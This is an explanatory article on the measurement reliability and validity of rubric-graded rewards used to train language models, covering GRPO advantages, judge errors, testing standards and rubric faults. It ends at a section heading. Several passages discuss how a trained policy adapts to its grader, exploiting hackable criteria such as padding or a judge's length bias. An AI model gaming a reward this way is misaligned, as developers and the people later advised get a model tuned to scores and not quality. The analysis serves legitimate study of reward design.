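# Psychometric reliability of rubric-graded rewards used to train language models

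## How does a rubric become a reward, and what does reliability mean here?

Rubric-graded rewards are a way to train language models on tasks that have no answer key. One model, the policy, writes a response. A second model, the judge, checks the response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually weighted. A formula turns the judge's decisions into a single number, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-reward responses more likely.

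Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the concept of a rubric to educational measurement in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models. Researchers in that field ask whether the same essay would get the same grade a second time (reliability) and whether the grade reflects the quality it is supposed to reflect (validity). Both questions also apply to a judge model, where the stakes are higher in one respect because the policy learns whatever the grades reward, including the judge's errors.

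### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in coding, it can run tests. Training on such scores is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in medicine, uses the example prompt "My baby has a fever". A good reply depends on details the parent has left out, such as the baby's age. Two good replies might not share a sentence, and a third reply might be right about fluids but wrong about whether to call a doctor. A program therefore can't grade these replies by comparing them with a stored answer.

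The older workaround is a reward model, a network that learns from human choices between pairs of responses. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to rely on surface features like length and formatting, and that they need many comparisons. They propose a separate rubric for each prompt instead, and presented this work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Evaluators were already using such rubrics to test models, for instance in the medical benchmark HealthBench, and *Rubrics as Rewards* extended their use to training.

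A language model wrote the criteria in their medical dataset from each question and its reference answer, averaging about seven or eight criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The rubric gives 5 points for the right dosing formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 3 for showing the arithmetic, and 2 for explaining one of the laboratory values. These criteria don't apply to the feverish baby, so that question needs its own rubric.

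Educational measurement distinguishes two ways of grading with such a list. Analytic scoring grades each criterion separately and combines the results, while holistic scoring gives one overall mark. Chen and colleagues add a third level, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Most rubrics in this literature are atomic, so the discussion from here on mainly concerns analytic scoring of yes-or-no criteria.

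### From verdicts to a reward

Let the judge's verdict on a criterion be 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. Write v₁, v₂, … vₖ for the verdicts on k criteria and w₁, w₂, … wₖ for the weights. The standard reward is a normalised weighted sum, the points the response earned divided by the points available:

R = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case in which the rubric has one criterion, "the answer matches the key", with a weight of 1.

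Some rubrics also contain penalty criteria, which describe something a response should avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives these criteria a negative weight, leaves them out of the denominator, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase them positively when computing the sum ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response that avoids the problem earns the points.

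In the feverish baby example, suppose the policy writes four responses and the rubric has four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The criteria, weights and verdicts in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Criterion (weight) | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once (4) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
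| Asks how old the baby is (3) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends fluids (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Reward minus group mean** | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| **Advantage** | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

Response 1 earns 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 of 10 points, hence 0.8. (The last two rows belong to the next step.)

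Gunjal and colleagues call this procedure explicit aggregation. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula sums the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, their alternative, the judge receives the whole rubric with the response and returns one mark. Their prompt asks for an integer from 1 to 10 that takes all the criteria into account, and they rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Implicit aggregation is therefore holistic scoring guided by an analytic rubric. The developer doesn't have to choose numerical weights, because the judge makes the trade-offs, but the separate verdicts are not recorded. If response 1 gets a 7, the mark doesn't show whether the judge accounted for the missing warning signs, or which verdict to check against a doctor's. Many psychometric analyses of grades need the separate verdicts.

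### From rewards to an update

What the policy learns from these four numbers depends on the training algorithm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates existing methods, and the most common algorithm among them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO's predecessor, PPO, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the average reward of those answers, called a rollout group, as the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, Gunjal and colleagues used 16, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 8.

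Each response then gets an advantage, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The mean in the table is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so response 1 has an advantage of 0.3 / 0.224 = 1.34. The algorithm applies that number to every token (word or piece of a word) in the response. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Response 2 is above its group's average, so its tokens become slightly more likely, even though it never tells the parent of a very young baby to see a doctor.

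A response's advantage thus depends only on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses. Adding the same constant to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, since the mean rises by the same amount. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026) explain both consequences for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

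The division by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it gives extra weight to prompts whose responses score nearly alike, and proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits it. The objection is stronger when the judge makes mistakes. If four responses all deserve exactly 0.6, and the judge wrongly fails one of them on the fluids criterion, the least important in the rubric and worth a tenth of the points, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. After the division, the misjudged response has an advantage of −1.73, larger in magnitude than any in the table, entirely because of that one mistake. Without the division, its advantage would be −0.075.

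### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest branch of psychometrics, starts from a simple equation. An observed score X is a true score T plus an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average the response would get if the grading could be repeated indefinitely under equivalent conditions, and the error is whatever a particular grading adds or takes away. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up as well, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences:

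reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the four rewards in the table are true scores, with a variance of 0.05. If the judge's errors have a variance of 0.0125, a typical reward is off by about 0.11, and the reliability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0125) = 0.8.

This ratio depends on the responses as much as on the judge. If the judge and its errors stay the same but the four responses are more alike, with a true variance of 0.0125, the reliability drops to 0.5. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated a judge that gets 4.72% of its verdicts wrong on ten-item checklists, and varied only how much the graded answers differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

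Given that result, low reliability doesn't necessarily mean the judge is poor, although people often read it that way. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) correctly explains a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error, but then treats a low value as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that a capable judge will also have low reliability on a set of near-identical answers. GRPO tends to produce such sets because it samples a handful of attempts at one prompt from one policy. A coefficient computed over a whole dataset also counts differences between prompts as true variance, but GRPO removes those differences by subtracting the group mean. The reliability that matters for training is therefore the one within the rollout group, and I expect it to be lower than the dataset-wide figure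 in most cases.

The other is that "repeating the grading" can mean several things. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, defines reliability as consistency across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. For a judge model, the counterparts might be a second run, a reworded instruction and a different model. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the first: the same judge graded 10 fixed responses 10 times each with the same prompt, and its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. This suggests that random variation between runs is small, but the test didn't cover other wordings or other judges.

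Agreement between repeated runs can greatly overstate a grade's reliability, at least in principle. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through a simulated dataset in which three judge models grade 120 short texts under four wordings of the same instruction, five times each. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree closely, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.94. The reliability of a single grading falls to 0.74 when differences between wordings and between models also count as error.

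### Errors that reorder and errors that shift

Generalizability theory, the extension of classical test theory that Kishore uses, splits error into two kinds. Relative error changes how responses compare with one another. Absolute error includes all of that and adds whatever moves every score up or down together, such as a judge that is harsh on everybody. It can therefore never be the smaller of the two, as *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* notes. Each kind has its own reliability ratio:

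reliability for ranking = Var(T) / (Var(T) + relative error variance)

reliability for score levels = Var(T) / (Var(T) + absolute error variance)

In Kishore's simulation, the reliability of a single grading is 0.74 when based on relative error and 0.67 when based on absolute error. Which one to use depends on the decision. *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs* uses schools as an example, where relative error matters for comparing two schools and absolute error matters for checking one school against a fixed threshold.

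GRPO compares each response's reward with those of the other responses to the same prompt, so if the judge gives each of the four responses 0.1 too much, the rewards become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the advantages don't change. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, derive the same result for each criterion when the judge returns a graded score instead of a yes or no. They write each score as a baseline, plus a gain if the response really meets the criterion, plus a residual. The baseline is the same for every response, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

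Relative error does not cancel. If the judge's only mistake is to miss the sentence about seeing a doctor in response 1, that response's reward falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the group's mean falls to 0.4, and the response's advantage falls from +1.34 to zero. Response 2 now has the highest advantage, +1.41, so training most reinforces a response that never tells the parent to see a doctor. The same wrong verdict also changes the other two advantages, raising response 3 from −0.45 to zero and lowering response 4 from −1.34 to −1.41.

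A lenient judge can still harm training. Its leniency cancels out only if it raises every response's score by the same amount, which rarely happens with yes-or-no verdicts. For example, a judge that passes every response on fluids adds 0.1 to responses 3 and 4 but nothing to responses 1 and 2, which already had the point. The judge in Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5, made mostly this kind of error. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Although such errors consistently favor the response, they narrow the gap between good responses and bad ones.

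### Consistent and wrong

A judge can give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. In test theory, the "true score" is only the average of the scores the judge would give, so it includes any mistake the judge always makes. Validity concerns whether the score means what its users take it to mean. The professional standards for testing, which the textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity* (2018) quotes, tie validity to the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so a judge that is good enough for comparing two finished models may not be good enough for training one.

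Kishore deliberately built simulated judges that favour longer texts more than the human raters do. For every 9.5 extra words, the judges' average mark rises by 0.23 points relative to the human mark, on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges still pass the usual checks. Repeated runs agree, and the average over all the models and wordings correlates at 0.88 with the human average, well above the customary minimum of 0.70. The bias shows up only when Kishore tests for length directly. Because the data are artificial, they don't show how strongly any real judge favours length, but they do show that a bias of this size can go undetected.

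The bias toward length even raises the reliability figure. All the simulated judges give extra marks to longer responses, so those marks look like real differences between responses. They add to the variance that counts as true, which is the numerator of the reliability ratio. This variance is 1.089 for the judges and 0.871 for the human raters.

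## What does educational measurement require of an analytic rubric?

Judges that favour long texts can pass every routine consistency check, which is one reason testing organisations ask for more than a reliability coefficient. Their main list of requirements is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American bodies publish jointly: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA).

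The newest edition of the testing standards in AERA, APA and NCME's *Open Access Files* dates from 2014. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people now revising it, and the programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a session on their work. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and automation. The 2014 edition already covers computer-based tests in general terms. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) quotes its rule that they be "held to the same requirements of technical quality as other tests". On that reading, a language-model judge must also meet those requirements, even though it is new.

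### Evidence for each use of a score

The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing (AERA, APA and NCME) require evidence of reliability suited to each intended use of a score (Standard 2.0), but set no minimum and leave the acceptable level to professional judgement. A decision that is hard to reverse, such as rejecting an applicant to a professional school, needs more precise scores than one that other information can correct.

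Standard 2.3 requires evidence of reliability for every score that somebody interprets, including subscores, because a total can be reliable when its parts are not. A developer who uses only the total from the feverish-baby rubric needs evidence about that total. If the developer also reads the verdicts on "asks how old the baby is" to find out whether the policy has learned to ask, that criterion needs its own evidence.

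Standard 2.4 calls for reliability data on differences between scores when those differences are what matters, as they are in GRPO. A comment on Standard 2.12 explains that estimating a test's reliability from children in several school years inflates the coefficient, because the older children's higher scores count as true variance. A dataset with many prompts can inflate reliability in the same way. In a hypothetical example, the variance in true quality is 0.08 between prompts and 0.01 among responses to the same prompt, and the error variance is 0.01. Reliability is then 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9 over the whole dataset, but only 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 within a rollout group.

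When scoring involves judgement, Standard 2.7 calls for evidence of both agreement between raters on the same response and consistency in an examinee's performance across tasks. GRPO grades each response on its own, so the update depends mainly on rater agreement. Consistency across tasks matters when a developer concludes from rubric scores that the trained model is good at medicine, because even perfect agreement about 50 answers is weak evidence of how well the model will answer the next 50 questions.

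The evidence also has to come from the grading actually used. Under Standard 2.8, organisations that score responses locally should collect their own reliability data, and AERA, APA and NCME warn that a study with specially trained raters can understate the error in everyday scoring. A developer who validates a rubric with a large judge model and then trains with a cheaper one runs the same risk. Anyone who reports that "the reliability is .90" also has to explain how they obtained the figure, from which examinees, and which sources of error it covers.

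### Cut scores and weights

A cut score separates passing scores from failing ones. A small error can reverse the decision only if the score is close to the cut, so Standard 2.14 calls for reporting the size of the typical error there. Standard 2.16 also calls for an estimate of how many examinees would get the same result if the whole procedure were repeated.

In a rubric reward, the nearest equivalent is a gate, a mandatory criterion whose failure removes all or part of the reward. If a judge gets 5% of its verdicts on a gate wrong, at random and independently each time, two gradings of the same response will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so almost one response in ten would pass once and fail once. Grading a second time can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time, so a gate also needs a check against gold labels, which are trusted verdicts from experts.

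A rubric's weights also need justification. In *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, ETS's guide to grading open-ended answers, McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) ask that the weights in an automated scoring model match the importance of what each feature represents, and that the developer document why. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric's weights as a testable claim about importance. They had a language model play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria were essential in 48 expert-written rubrics. Ten of the rubrics gave more weight to the criteria the panel considered less essential, though some of those disagreements may be the panel's mistakes.

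### What a rubric achieves without trained raters

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies of rubrics in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007). They concluded that rubrics can make the scoring of complex work more reliable, especially if they are analytic, topic-specific, and accompanied by example responses or rater training. They did not find that using a rubric makes a judgement valid.

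Most of the exact-agreement rates in their review were between 55% and 75%. These rates are hard to compare with those for language-model judges, because agreement depends on the number of levels in the scale. Two raters who guess at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no criterion but a fifth of the time on a five-level scale. A judge that matches experts on 75% of yes-or-no verdicts may therefore be doing worse than a pair of teachers who match on 60% of five-level marks.

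A guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) draws on the review to recommend analytic rubrics for judging individuals and holistic rubrics for cheap, large-scale assessment of populations. Training with rubric rewards combines the two situations because it requires judging each response individually, at a volume closer to that of a national survey.

Per-prompt rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues are already analytic and topic-specific. The other two conditions, examples and training, depend on how the developer prepares the judge.

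### How a testing programme controls its raters

ETS explains that in a well-run programme, it must not matter which rater scores a response. McCaffrey and colleagues describe how programmes try to achieve this.

Experts first choose benchmark papers, also called exemplars, and agree on a score for each. The set includes unusual responses as well as typical ones. New raters study the rubric and the benchmarks, then take a qualifying test on other responses with known scores. Those who fail may retrain and try again. ETS's *Fair, unbiased and accurate scoring* describes a programme in which raters have to pass such a test every time they score.

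Once scoring begins, supervisors mix pre-scored responses in with the new ones. In McCaffrey and colleagues' case study of a writing test, about one response in twenty was pre-scored. In a second programme, which used human raters only once a year, the rate was one in ten. Supervisors also rescore some responses themselves. If a rater's accuracy falls below a set level, the programme retrains or removes the rater and may discard the scores already given.

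The seeded responses measure accuracy. To measure agreement, the writing test had a second rater score a random 5% of responses. It used weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. Kappa had historically ranged from 0.73 to 0.83 between raters and from 0.78 to 0.85 between raters and the consensus scores. A monthly figure outside the historical range led to an investigation.

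Testing programmes adjudicate large disagreements between raters. In the same writing test, when a human and a scoring program differed by more than one point, a second human graded the response and the final score was the average of all three. Other testing programmes replace the earlier scores with a senior rater's. In a variant used for Texas school tests, human scorers grade the responses that the scoring program graded with low confidence. The program performed poorly on those responses in spring 2024, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024), which suggests that the right responses were being sent to humans. A training run could send doubtful verdicts to a second judge model, but both models may make the same mistake.

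The last control detects drift, a gradual change in the standard that raters apply. Each year the writing programme mixed 2,000 responses from the previous three years with current ones, without telling the raters which were old. Staff investigated if the responses originally scored 2 now averaged above 2.25 or below 1.75, and they did the same at every other score.

Language models used as graders can change over time because their providers update and withdraw them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 essays and compared older and newer versions of several of them. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest change would have required about 100 essays. One provider withdrew a model during the study.

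Machines can also be held to a stricter standard of repeatability than human raters. The Center for Assessment (2026), an American non-profit, wants scoring systems in operational use to be deterministic, so that the same response always gets the same score. Judge models often fail this requirement because they sample their words at random. Averaging several runs makes the score more stable, but Sunkavalli found that it did not bring the judges up to human accuracy.

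### Thresholds for automated scoring

Testing organisations had to decide when a program could grade essays long before language models took on the job. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), wrote guidelines for using automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. McCaffrey and colleagues restate the numerical limits that came out of this work:

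- The weighted kappa between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average automated score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.10 or 0.15 standard deviations. Similar limits apply within subgroups of test takers.

A program can meet the first limit and still fail the second. For example, if two humans agree at 0.85 and the program agrees with them at 0.72, the loss is 0.13.

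The figure of 0.70 comes from human scoring, where it is a common minimum for reliability, so it holds the program to the same standard as a person. McCaffrey and colleagues consider this generous to the program. A human rater's errors are usually unrelated to anything else about the response, but a program's errors may follow a pattern, such as a preference for long words. A program with the same kappa as a human rater can therefore make more harmful errors.

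They also advise against using the limits as automatic pass marks. Weighted kappa tends to be lower on short scales, so 0.70 is a stricter requirement for a yes-or-no criterion than for a five-point essay mark, and they allow a somewhat lower limit for short scales. At ETS, when agreement between two humans was below 0.60, programs trained to predict their scores were nearly always too inaccurate to use. A judge model that follows written criteria doesn't have to learn from those scores, but its developer still needs dependable gold labels to check it against.

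### When the score trains a model

McCaffrey and colleagues set stricter limits where an automated score replaces human scores, where it makes up most of the result, and where the result has serious consequences. A judge used to train a language model usually meets the first two conditions, since no human grades the response and the reward has no other source. But any single verdict has tiny consequences, so the errors that matter are different.

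Random errors partly cancel over many verdicts. If the typical error in one reward is 0.11, the typical error in the average of 400 independent gradings is about 0.11 / √400 = 0.0055. But if the judge always scores long answers 0.05 too high, averaging more gradings of them doesn't reduce that error. When a school grades one pupil once, it can tolerate a small bias more easily than a large random error. In training, the small bias tends to be the more serious problem. Each verdict changes the model only slightly, but the stakes of the whole run are higher because the combined updates produce a model that may advise real parents.

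A judge that marks every response down by the same amount would fail the third limit's check on average scores, but GRPO removes that error by comparing responses within a group. The subgroup version of the check becomes more important, applied to long and short responses, or confident and cautious ones, instead of groups of test takers. It would have caught the length bias in Kishore's simulation, where judges added 0.23 points for 9.5 extra words. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation of true human scores (√0.871 ≈ 0.93), well over the limit of 0.15.

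The least familiar change is that the examinee adapts to the grader. A policy gets a score for every response and changes in whatever direction raises it, whereas candidates who study for an exam sit it only a few times and rarely see a score for every draft. Even without this adaptation, automated scores become less accurate when the distribution of examinees' scores changes, as the Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* points out, and training is meant to change that distribution. Qualifying a judge on responses from the start of a run therefore doesn't qualify it for those at the end. The seeded set needs new expert-graded responses from the current policy, along with some of the old ones to detect drift in the judge itself.

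The table lists tests of a rubric reward based on these requirements. Its numerical limits come from essay scoring, so they are starting points for training language models.

| Requirement | The reward passes if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Precision suited to the use | The developer reports reliability within rollout groups, for the judge and prompt used in training | AERA, APA and NCME |
| Agreement with experts | Weighted kappa with expert verdicts is at least 0.70 (somewhat lower for yes-or-no criteria) and less than 0.10 below the experts' agreement with each other | Williamson and colleagues |
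| No favoured type of response | For long, short, confident and cautious responses alike, the judge's average is within 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations of the experts' | McCaffrey and colleagues |
| Qualified and monitored graders | The judge passes a test on gold-labelled responses before training, and again during the run on both old and fresh ones | McCaffrey and colleagues |
| Justified weights | The developer gives a reason for the weights, and experts rank the criteria in broadly the same order | Aich and colleagues |
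| Dependable gates | The developer reports how often two gradings give the same pass or fail, and how often that result matches the gold label | AERA, APA and NCME |

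## Are the criteria written so that graders can apply them consistently?

Qualifying a judge only helps if the criteria specify what to look for. If the feverish-baby rubric contained the criterion "gives clear and adequate safety advice", two careful doctors could disagree about the same reply without either making a mistake, and so could two judge models.

### What makes a criterion gradable

That criterion makes two demands at once, so a grader has to decide what to do with a reply that is clear but leaves out something important. Neither "clear" nor "adequate" has a defined threshold. Nothing in the wording points to a sentence that a grader could find in the reply and offer as evidence. A repaired version might split it in two:

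- Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once.
- Names at least two of these warning signs: trouble breathing, being hard to wake, a rash that doesn't fade when pressed.

A grader can now judge each point by looking for the relevant words. But a reply that names a different, equally valid warning sign gets no credit for it, so the rubric writer has to list every valid sign or accept equivalents.

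Shan and Shao point out that vague criteria are common because rubric writers tend to say what to evaluate but not how. They describe a system, EvoLM, that revises its own criteria during training. One criterion began as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" and ended as "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". This precision may matter more for smaller judges than for larger ones.

Compound criteria are harder to spot because they often look precise. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied them in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split each compound criterion into equally weighted parts and had the same judge regrade the same responses. If a 6-point criterion requires all of three facts, a response with two of them gets 0 points before the split and 4 after. If the criterion requires at least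 one of the three, a response with one fact gets 6 points before the split and 2 after.

As this arithmetic predicts, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8 to 16 points out of 100, and splitting "all of" criteria raised them by 19. If the judge had simply become harsher or more lenient, both sets of scores would have moved in the same direction.

The ranking of the six models did not change. That is less reassuring for training, because GRPO compares single responses rather than averages over hundreds of conversations. Under "at least one of", a response with one fact earns the same points as a response with all three, so training on this criterion does not push the policy toward the fuller response. The physician may have intended this, in which case splitting the criterion would be a mistake. Compound criteria also need a strict judge, since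 some judges pass a response that meets only half the requirement.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich and colleagues sort such faults into nine failure modes in their RubrIc-Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). They developed it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, revising the categories until they found no new kinds of fault in further rubrics. The examples below are based on theirs.

| Failure mode | What is wrong | Example |
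|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Evaluative words have no objective anchor | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check facts but has nothing to check them against | "Totals are correct", for 30 invoices with no answer key |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | 10 points for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
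| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
| Rigid | The criterion is stricter than the task | Code for reading a data file must use one particular library |
| Redundant | Several criteria reward the same thing | "Clear writing", "clarity of prose" and "easy to understand" |
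| Hackable | Padding can earn full marks | At least 10 pros and 10 cons, with no check that they are relevant |
| Misaligned | The criterion grades the wrong objective | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | In a decision memo, 15 points for the filename, headings and one statistic, and 1 point for the right decision |

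Aich and colleagues class subjective language, ungrounded verification and bundling as threats to reliability. They class the rest as threats to content validity, or how well the criteria represent what the task requires. A rubric with serious validity faults can still produce consistent grades. For example, graders can agree on whether a haiku contains five citations, even though a haiku doesn't need citations.

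People apply the taxonomy fairly consistently. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, tested an earlier version with eight modes and found 87% agreement between pairs of annotators, with an average kappa of 0.64. Language models apply it much less consistently. Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for the same eight modes in HealthBench Professional, and the average kappa between models ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the mode. One model called 11% of the criteria non-atomic and another 30%. Yet when models decided whether responses met these same criteria, their kappas were between 0.74 and 0.88. Close agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked, or could check, the criteria for faults.

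### Which criteria are essential?

To measure content validity, Aich and colleagues use a statistic that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, the content validity ratio (CVR). A panel of N experts votes on whether each criterion is essential. If n of them say yes, then

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

On a panel of five, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6 when four experts vote yes. It is 1 when all five vote yes, 0.2 when three do, and −1 when none do. Aich and colleagues treat a criterion as core if its ratio is above zero. This is a low threshold for a panel of five, since a criterion would pass half the time if the experts voted by tossing coins.

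The language model GPT-5.5 played the experts. It wrote five profiles for each task and then voted in each role. For a review of emergency heart care, the panel consisted of a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. Five roles played by one model probably share its blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. As a check, Aich and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with three models from other companies and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the results came from a quirk of GPT-5.5, but it doesn't show that real cardiologists and paramedics would vote the same way.

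The earlier finding that ten of 48 expert-written rubrics give more weight to less essential criteria also comes from these votes. Aich and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between weight and CVR for each rubric. They excluded 12 of the original 60 rubrics because the correlation can't be calculated when every criterion in a rubric has the same CVR. The correlation averaged only 0.195 and was negative in ten rubrics. A few of those ten may be noise, because the count includes any rubric even slightly below zero and a single changed vote moves a criterion's CVR by 0.4.

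Their other test of the weights is failure score retention (FSR). This is the largest share of the points a response can keep after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. When all weights are positive,

FSR = 1 − (smallest weight of a core criterion / sum of all weights)

Suppose the panel considers two criteria in the feverish-baby rubric core: seeing a doctor (4 points of 10) and the baby's age (3 points). A reply that fails only the first scores 0.6 and a reply that fails only the second scores 0.7, so the FSR is the higher of the two, 0.7. In the table's decision-memo example, a memo with the wrong decision can still earn 15 of 16 points, or 0.94.

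The expert-written rubrics had an average FSR of 0.95, partly because of their length. A rubric with 20 equally important criteria, all weighted equally, also has an FSR of 0.95, even though nothing is wrong with its weights. FSR is safer for comparing two versions of one rubric than for comparing a short rubric with a long one.

### Can anyone find the faults?

Aich and colleagues then deliberately damaged good rubrics to test whether the type of damage could be identified. They used 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional office tasks and half for technical computer tasks, and introduced every failure mode except miscalibrated weighting, which they tested separately. Damaging half of the criteria in each rubric produced 480 variants. Damaging about a quarter or three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics produced another 240, for a total of 720.

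For each variant, they computed 17 measures, such as the average CVR and the number of criteria. They then used a simple classifier to predict the fault from the changes in these measures. It was right for 75.0% of the 480 main variants, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the task and the rubric, identified the fault correctly 56.7% of the time.

The comparison favours the classifier, which had learned from labelled examples and could compare every rubric with its undamaged version. Claude had neither advantage. Its test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics, and it recognised only 18% of them as sound. Like Claude, a developer who inherits a doubtful rubric has no undamaged version to compare it with.

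Ungrounded verification was especially hard to detect. Claude missed all 60 cases, and the 17 measures barely changed. Bundling made rubrics look better by raising the average relevance of their criteria, since a merged criterion covers more of the task. A developer who selects rubrics by average relevance will therefore tend to select compound criteria.

The experiment does not show how much each fault affects grading, because all 17 measures come from the rubric, not from graded responses. Aich and colleagues suggest training policies on rewards from clean and damaged rubrics as the next step.

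### Predicting the verdict without the response

Even a well-written criterion does not help if the judge largely ignores the response. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a criterion's text predicts the verdict. Four models answered questions from HealthBench, and a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether the answers met the criteria. A classifier then predicted these verdicts from the criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

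Being able to predict verdicts from a criterion's wording doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are hard to meet. If models rarely ask how old a baby is, a classifier can learn that "asks how old the baby is" usually fails, and it will be right even if the judge reads every answer perfectly. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this possibility and don't claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

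The researchers' follow-up experiment is stronger evidence against this particular judge. For each of 493 criteria, another model wrote one response meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of the pairs, while random guessing would average 25%. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44% of the pairs and got both wrong in the rest, so only about 60% of its individual verdicts were correct. The researchers inspected the responses, but some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

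They also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the responses fixed. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. These figures are harder to interpret because a response can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics". Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were failures of this kind.

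Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so stronger judges may do much better. If a judge did decide from the criterion alone, GRPO would limit the damage, because every response in the group would get the same verdict. The policy would then learn nothing from that criterion, rather than something false.

### Do two rubrics for the same prompt give the same scores?

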